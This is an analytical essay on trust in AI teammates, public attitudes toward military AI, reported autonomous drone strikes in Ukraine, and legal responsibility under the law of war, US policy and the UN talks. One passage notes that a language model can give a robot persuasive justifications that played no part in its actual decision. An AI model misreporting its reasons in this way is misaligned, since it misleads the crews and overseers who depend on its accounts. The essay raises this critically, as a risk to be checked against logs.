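People can distrust a machine's ethics and still rely on its skills. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports focus groups with people who had worked with a simulated teammate that broke ethical rules. Participants trusted the teammate less afterwards but still thought it could perform its tasks. A single trust score can hide this difference. An operator might reasonably trust the patrol's planning agent to find the fastest detour but not to choose a route that is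 safe for the residents.

*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, in which two people worked with an AI teammate that an experimenter secretly played. Unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust. By the third mission, trust in the AI had returned to its level after the first, but the AI had already acted ethically or unethically in that first mission. The result therefore doesn't show that people regained the trust they had before the first unethical act.

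One unethical robot might also damage trust in the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine makes people trust the whole group less. It also reports that experienced pilots can tell the good drones from the bad. That skill is useful for technical faults such as a damaged sensor. But if four robots run the same software and one mistakes firewood for a rifle, the operator should trust all four less, because the other three would probably make the same mistake.

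### Apologies, explanations and justifications

It is unsurprising, and probably good, that apologies from AI teammates fail to restore trust. A person who apologises usually feels some regret and has a reputation to lose, so the apology is some evidence that they will behave better. Software can produce an apology without any change to the part that caused the harm. If the patrol's robot apologised for shooting the civilian and went back to work with the same settings, the crew would be right not to trust it any more than they did before the apology.

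Justifications seem to repair trust in a robot better than explanations do. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* defines an explanation as giving only the reason for an action, and a justification as also naming the norm or value that the action upheld. Suppose a robot stops escorting a wounded civilian and returns to the vehicle. "The rear camera had failed" is an explanation, and "I had to protect the crew, who had no cover from behind" is a justification. In three experiments with 3,596 people in total, justifications did more than explanations to reduce moral disapproval and restore how trustworthy the robot seemed, even among people who disagreed with its decision.

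Having a robot justify its actions is promising for real dilemmas, where a decent teammate has to violate one norm to respect another, but riskier when the robot has made a mistake. A language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any action, and the value it names may have played no part in the robot's decision. An army should therefore check the justification against the robot's logs before showing it to the crew. Otherwise it may restore trust that the robot's behavior doesn't warrant.

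### The teammate as a learner

Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and an unethical act might not make them trust it less. Once they thought the machine had matured, the same act would probably reduce their trust.

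To trust the machine again, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could follow a machine's reasoning. They would also expect it to show that it was improving or had a plan to improve. These conditions are more demanding than an apology and closer to what should restore trust.

The comparison with a child is appealing because the pilots don't try to blame the machine, but they were describing how they expected to feel. In the Belgian experiments, cadets who actually received an AI's advice rated themselves as less responsible for their decisions. A pilot's sense of parental responsibility might likewise weaken after a few hundred flights in which the machine did most of the work.

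Comparing the machine to a child is also misleading in some ways. A parent watches a child grow up, whereas a contractor trains the machine out of the pilot's sight and may change it overnight with an update. Parents also keep guns away from small children rather than accept a death as part of how they learn. If a machine can't yet bear moral responsibility, it makes sense to restrict what it may do rather than forgive it more easily. Someone other than the pilot should use tests to decide when the machine has matured, because a pilot who has flown with it for months may have grown fond of it.

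Soldiers also want to know where their own responsibility ends. A commentary on autonomous wingmen in War on the Rocks argues that the Air Force should tell its crews how far they are responsible for a system's behaviour as conditions change, and that without this guidance they have no reason to trust the system. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) surveyed US service members about a hypothetical war and found that their trust in a machine depended on its technical specifications, its effectiveness and regulatory oversight. They generally doubted the merits of teaming with machines. The survey had just under 100 usable responses from a convenience sample, so it only hints at what soldiers in general think.

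### Public support in nine countries

Public opinion also affects which machines an army can use. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the machine's role grew from analysis to independent action. The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries.

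| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Control drones that jam enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
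| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

In all nine countries, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. Automation affected ratings more for the lethal uses. In Germany, a system that destroys units independently was rated 0.65 points lower than one that suggests attacks, while a system that controls the jamming drones was rated only 0.19 points lower than one that recommends evacuation routes. Still, the average rating for the autonomous lethal system was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom.

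The effect of automation is hard to isolate because each combination had only one question, and the questions differed in other ways. Only the last question said that no human would intervene. The jamming drones counted as autonomous, but a respondent could easily have imagined an operator watching them. The lethal system was defensive and aimed at "enemy units", with no mention of civilians. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an offensive weapon would probably meet more principled opposition.

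The answers also depended heavily on the wording. German respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average of 6.17 out of 7. Yet they gave the system that makes such decisions without human control an average rating of 4.15, and about a quarter of them did not rate it. Many people may sincerely hold the principle but not apply it to a system that a survey describes as a defence against enemy forces.

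Jungherr and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of support across the six uses was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for that belief went with about 0.45 points more support for military AI. People who were more willing to accept military force were also more supportive. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted overall support, but it did predict lower ratings for the fully autonomous lethal system. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support.

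Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their own country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it, or they may just regard AI as important, for good and ill. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measured everyone only once, so it can't show that believing in AI's benefits causes people to support its military use.

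American opinion looks less permissive in a poll for ITIF (2026), a Washington technology-policy think tank. In that poll, 54% of US adults were very concerned about AI weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement, and only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. Asking whether something is worrying invites a different answer from asking whether it is appropriate, so neither result fully captures public opinion.

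Information about a weapon's mistakes can also change opinions. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Telling people about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support for a weapon before its first serious accident may therefore be a poor predictor of support afterwards.

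### What these judgements can justify

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons sometimes treat public opinion as a legal argument, citing the Martens Clause of the Hague Conventions. The clause covers cases the written rules don't address and, as quoted in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, refers to "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". But polls record people's immediate answers rather than the considered judgment that "conscience" suggests. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) warns that polls on military drones can also bias the answers, for instance by asking about one use instead of the features that make the technology new.

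*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites evidence that public opinion still influences officers and policymakers. An army that ignores it may lose permission to use even a well-designed system after one accident. It may also lose the trust of its own crews, who read the same news as the public.

None of this settles who is responsible for the death on the patrol. Even if most of the public blamed the operator, the operator would still have had seven seconds too few. In the mine experiment, the share of people who condemned the repairman's inaction more than doubled when they had judged a robot first, but his responsibility can't have changed with the order of the questions. Considered moral judgements count as evidence in ethics, because a theory that conflicts with all of them is probably wrong. But a quick rating of a short story is weak evidence, especially when the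 reader doesn't know who set the robot's default or what the tests had found.

Public support should count for more when the question is what risks a country may take in its citizens' name. Citizens pay for the weapons and share some responsibility for how their army uses them, so they should have a say. But other people are at risk too. The nine-country survey did not include Ukraine or any other active war zone, and the residents of the town where the patrol is working have had no chance to say whether they accept an armed robot on their street.

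## Attacks without operator contact and who answers in law

An enemy can take the operator out of the loop by jamming the radio. If the patrol's armed robot fires unless someone vetoes the shot, it becomes an off-the-loop weapon as soon as the link fails, however the army has classified it. Some drones in Ukraine now fly without a link from the start, so jamming can't disconnect them, but nobody can call them back.

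### What people still decide

Before such a flight, people choose the area, the time and the kind of target. The machine then picks which object to attack. All human supervision happens before launch and covers a category of objects, and it may be that no one has looked at any of them that day.

An area limit works if the people who set it know who is inside and nobody else enters afterwards. A time limit helps where people come and go at regular hours. A limit on the kind of target depends on the recognition software, and it doesn't settle which objects of that kind are lawful targets. For example, a fuel tank at an airbase and one at a gas station may look much the same from the air.

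Neither an artillery shell nor a drone without operator contact can be called back. But the artillery crew fires at a place somebody has picked, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. A drone that searches for its own target may attack something no person has seen, and the information behind the launch gets older as the drone flies.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The earlier of the two best-known cases took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist two years later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front to find and attack targets by themselves. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Human pilots later inspected the area with other drones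 and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The account relies on a statement by a man who sells drone technology. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because it officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. Other officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

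If the dead were Russian soldiers who were neither wounded nor surrendering, killing them was probably lawful in itself. But Kokhanovskyy also said that "everything it sees will be killed," which is worrying. If that is literally true, the drones would also have attacked a medic, a soldier with his hands up or a villager who had come back for some belongings. Nobody watched the attack, so nobody can now check whether they did. The later flight could count bodies, but it could hardly show whether one of the men had been trying to surrender.

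### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the newspaper that operators had sent the drone to that gas station and that it selected its final target by itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station and blew up there.

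Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that no one was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Experts also read the unencrypted data on board, including code that showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise. All of this evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. The account still seems likely to be true because several independent pieces of physical evidence fit it.

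The three people died because the drone could not fly round a building, and it never reached the target it had picked. It had not picked them as targets, and a missile with a fixed target might have hit the same building. But the drone had no link to an operator. With a live picture, an operator might have steered it clear of the building, or called off the attack on seeing people nearby.

In September, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) described a test in which a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn. The Russian operators at Zaporizhzhia had also set a location. How well such a boundary protects civilians depends on how much the person who draws it knows about the people inside it. It protects them very well when it surrounds an empty test range, but hardly at all when it surrounds a gas station in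 an inhabited city.

### Verifying a target nobody will see

In Zaporizhzhia, the duties to verify the target and take precautions applied before the launch, to the operators and their superiors.

A gas station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. It may be a military objective if army trucks fill up there. If only residents do, the attack was unlawful as soon as someone entered the destination, regardless of which tank the drone later chose. Neither the Insider nor Meduza mentions any military use of the station.

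Even if the station did supply the army, the attackers had to do everything feasible to verify this, and they had to weigh the expected deaths among customers and staff against the military advantage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, doubts that people can meet such duties with these weapons, because developers teach the software what a category of object looks like and never show it the actual target. This objection is stronger against the Bakhmut test than against the Zaporizhzhia attack, because people can study recent pictures of a known gas station but can't verify a target that a drone has yet to find somewhere in a field.

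The duty to call off an attack is harder to apply to a drone without a link, because once it is in the air nobody can stop it if a bus pulls up at the station. A defender of the attack could reply that the law only requires what is feasible, and that cancelling was not feasible. But attackers must also choose means that keep civilian harm low. If they could have used a weapon with a working link, choosing one they could not stop looks like a breach of that duty, at least in a city. If jamming ruled out every weapon with a link, they had to ask whether the attack could go ahead.

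### The intent needed for a war crime

A breach of the law of war is not automatically a war crime. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person normally has to act with intent and knowledge. Someone intends a result if they mean to cause it or know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks about Zaporizhzhia, "Who intended those deaths?" and points out that the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim.

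One possible charge is deliberately directing an attack at a civilian object, which is a war crime whether or not anyone dies. If prosecutors could show that the operators knew the station was civilian, they would not need to prove what the operators expected the software to do.

The charge would be much harder to prove if the station was a lawful target. Prosecutors would have to show that those responsible knew the attack would cause civilian harm clearly out of proportion to the advantage. Knowing in general that such drones sometimes go wrong would probably not be enough.

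Suppose each of the six drones had a 10% chance of exploding away from its target. The chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%.$$

After 50 launches, the chance that at least one drone has gone astray is above 99%. A commander who keeps launching can be practically certain that this will happen eventually, even though each launch will probably go well. Criminal courts try particular attacks, so near-certainty about the series doesn't easily establish intent in any one case. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for some attacks on civilians, which would fit this situation better, but the International Criminal Court's general rule is stricter.

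Even a strong case might never come to trial. Ukraine has joined the International Criminal Court and Russia hasn't, so the court could hear a case about Zaporizhzhia but would struggle to get a Russian suspect into custody.

### What a commander should have known

A superior who did not order the attack might still answer for it under command responsibility. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* examines how this doctrine would apply to autonomous cyber weapons, and most of the analysis also applies to drones.

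A commander's liability depends largely on what counts as knowledge. In the Blaškić case of 2004, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected negligence as a standard. A superior had to have information that put him on notice of crimes, and "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". By that standard, having read what the drone could do would not by itself make a general liable. Article 28 of the Rome Statute also covers military commanders who "should have known", so a prosecutor would have a better chance at the International Criminal Court.

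The doctrine also requires an underlying crime, which a drone can't commit because it can't form intent. If the crew that launched it knowingly attacked a civilian gas station, their superior may be liable for failing to prevent or punish the attack. The superior isn't liable under this doctrine if the crew committed no crime, however careless the operation was. Prosecutors can charge a commander who personally approved the attack without relying on this doctrine.

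The case against commanders gets stronger with time. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. A commander who let a crew send another one to a gas station after The New York Times published its findings in August could hardly claim to have had no warning. However, because the drones send back no video, a commander can stay ignorant by not asking what happened.

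Written procedures would make such ignorance harder to excuse. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, has published an article with five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. A commander who skipped a required check would struggle to argue that they could not have known.

### State responsibility

International law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission drafted, the conduct of a state organ counts as conduct of the state. If a Russian unit launched the drone, Russia is responsible even if software made the last choice. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns lawyers against using Article 8 instead, which covers groups outside the state and requires proof of effective control over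 the specific operation. The International Court of Justice once found that even financing a group, equipping it and selecting its targets did not meet that test.

State responsibility closes the gap in attribution better than any criminal rule. Ukraine would still have to show that the attack broke the law of war. It would also need somewhere to bring the claim, and Russia can refuse to take part or to pay.

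The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a category of "war torts", which would make states liable for the harm their autonomous weapons cause. The proposal fits the Zaporizhzhia deaths well, because the families could have a claim against Russia even if nobody had criminal intent. It could give a later peace settlement or claims commission a clearer basis for compensation, though it would not force Russia to pay.

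### The makers

Nvidia made the drone's small onboard computer, a civilian robotics module. The company confirmed to The New York Times that photographs of the recovered hardware showed its product, but it denied selling such parts in Russia and said it could not track each one through independent resellers. Holding Nvidia liable for the deaths would mean holding the maker of a general-purpose part responsible for nearly anything a buyer does with it. The sellers who get such parts past the export restrictions are easier to blame. The Insider reports that Ukraine found the same type of module in a Russian cruise missile, with a manufacturing date after the restrictions had come into force.

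Whoever trained the software to look for propane tanks is much closer to the harm. That developer knew the product was a weapon and chose, or at least accepted, the kind of target. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and it can convict someone of helping with a crime only if they meant to make it easier. An engineer who thought the tanks would be at military depots might well escape conviction. A lawsuit for a defective product would depend on national law, and the victims' families have little hope of winning one in Russia.

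Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable and criticises the UN experts' latest text for giving them no responsibility. This is reasonable where a company controls what the weapon recognises or hides its test results, but less so where the customer has taken that control away. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a June 2026 White House memorandum barred AI companies from disabling models that the US military has deployed. A developer that can't switch off its model should answer for what it delivered and what it disclosed, while the military should answer for continuing to use the model.

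The AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons, and Constantin reports that the government blacklisted it. Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk.

### Attributing an attack at three levels

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* also sets out a scheme that separates three questions: which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. An answer to one does not settle the others. The scheme is for cyber operations, but it can be applied to the two drone cases:

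| Level | What it takes | Zaporizhzhia | Bakhmut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Several independent pieces of forensic evidence that a state's system carried out the attack | Wreckage, data from the drone and the lack of radio signals, all from Ukraine | The maker's account |
| Operational | A record of the unit or commander that configured and launched the system | The published accounts name no unit | The published accounts name no unit |
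| Command | A commander who knew or should have known what kind of acts to expect, and took no reasonable measures | Unknown without that record | Unknown without that record |

The same gap appears in the cyber cases. The technical evidence on Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, points strongly to the United States and Israel, but no public document shows which commander authorised it. In each case, the state that acted holds the evidence needed for the second and third levels and has little reason to share it.

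Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave few logs or videos, which makes an attack harder to check and easier to deny. This is true of the flight itself, but people make their decisions before it. Even without a radio link, an army could record the area, the time, the permitted targets, the expected civilian presence and the name of the person who approved them. Requiring this record before every launch would take little effort and help honest commanders as much as investigators.

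Someone outside the army also has to see the record. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber operation. Of the six democracies it examines, at most one, the United States, has committees that could lawfully receive such a notice now, and only for some operations. The laws that give the other countries' committees access to secrets mostly exclude operations that are still under way. A committee might therefore review a drone campaign only after it has ended, when it is too late to stop any of the launches.

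### Does the law need new rules?

Those who think existing law is enough argue that whoever deploys a weapon answers for what it does. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript made by speech recognition, records the statement.

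The Zaporizhzhia case supports this view better than treaty campaigners might expect. The most serious accusation is that people sent an explosive drone to a civilian gas station, which the law already forbids. A new treaty would not bring the operators to court either, because the obstacles are missing evidence and an uncooperative state.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that the law of war assumes each attack results from one decision, while a group of linked machines may produce an attack that nobody decided on. When drones are behind enemy lines and out of contact, people may not even find out what the drones hit. He also argues that soldiers have become so entangled with technology that the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice is nearly a legal fiction. That goes too far, because someone chose the gas station, and treating such choices as a fiction would help that person avoid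 blame.

A better argument for new rules is that they could make violations easier to prove. The present rules often depend on what a commander knew about an attack, and the commander's own side has most of the evidence. Investigators could check compliance with a simpler rule by examining the wreckage. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the others to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. If that rule had been in force and Russia had accepted it, code that made a drone look for propane tanks would be strong evidence of a violation, regardless of intent. The Bakhmut test would have broken the ban on targeting people.

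A drawback of the ICRC's proposed rule is that it would forbid an autonomous attack on enemy soldiers in a trench far from any civilian, or on an ordinary fuel depot that the enemy's army had taken over. A country fighting an invasion under heavy jamming might refuse to give up either kind of attack. Wood's philosophical defence of carefully limited weapons would also permit some attacks that the rule forbids. The rule still seems right in a town, because software cannot reliably tell when a civilian object has become a military one.

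### The American directive

US policy does not require a person to approve each shot. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so the Pentagon could in principle approve a drone that flies without a link to its operator.

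It would first have to pass several checks. The weapon must work in realistic tests against an enemy who tries to defeat it. It must also keep to the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, end the attack or ask an operator. A drone without a link can't ask, so it must be able to end the attack by itself. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the Pentagon has to test it again, so a robot like the patrol's, which learned from a week of wrapped rifles, would need retesting. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but now has to tell Congress.

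On June 5, 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the current version. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order to ask how a faster process would protect troops and civilians. One of his concerns was that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. This seems a serious risk for a weapon without a link to an operator, because nobody could interrupt the deception.

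Congress may put part of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June. The bill repeats the requirement for appropriate human judgement and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill leaves open what that judgement would involve, but it would make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The reporting rule may be the more useful part. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress could remove a duty set by statute.

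### The UN text and the Geneva conference

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the UN meeting that the report defines these weapons. The Congressional Research Service had noted that there was no international definition. He said the report also requires human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and people who can understand the weapon's expected effects in different circumstances.

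An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), barred states from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them afterwards. The final report may be weaker in places. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

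The text is not a treaty. The group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which means states had not agreed whether any of it should bind them. The text also does little about drones that have lost contact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the report covers control before and during use, but once an enemy jams the link, the only human control left is the choices made before launch.

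The next step was a conference in Geneva from November 16. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the stronger plan that Peru's ambassador put forward in October. States would have negotiated for 15 days in each of the next two years and completed a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft a year earlier.

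The conference ended on November 21. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The expert group will draft the accord in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate.

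The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Under the CCW's consensus rule, that majority can't adopt a protocol if one member objects, and the objectors may include states that are already testing the weapons. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them. It would bind only the states that joined, but it could settle what those states may buy and what records they must keep when they launch a drone they can't call back.
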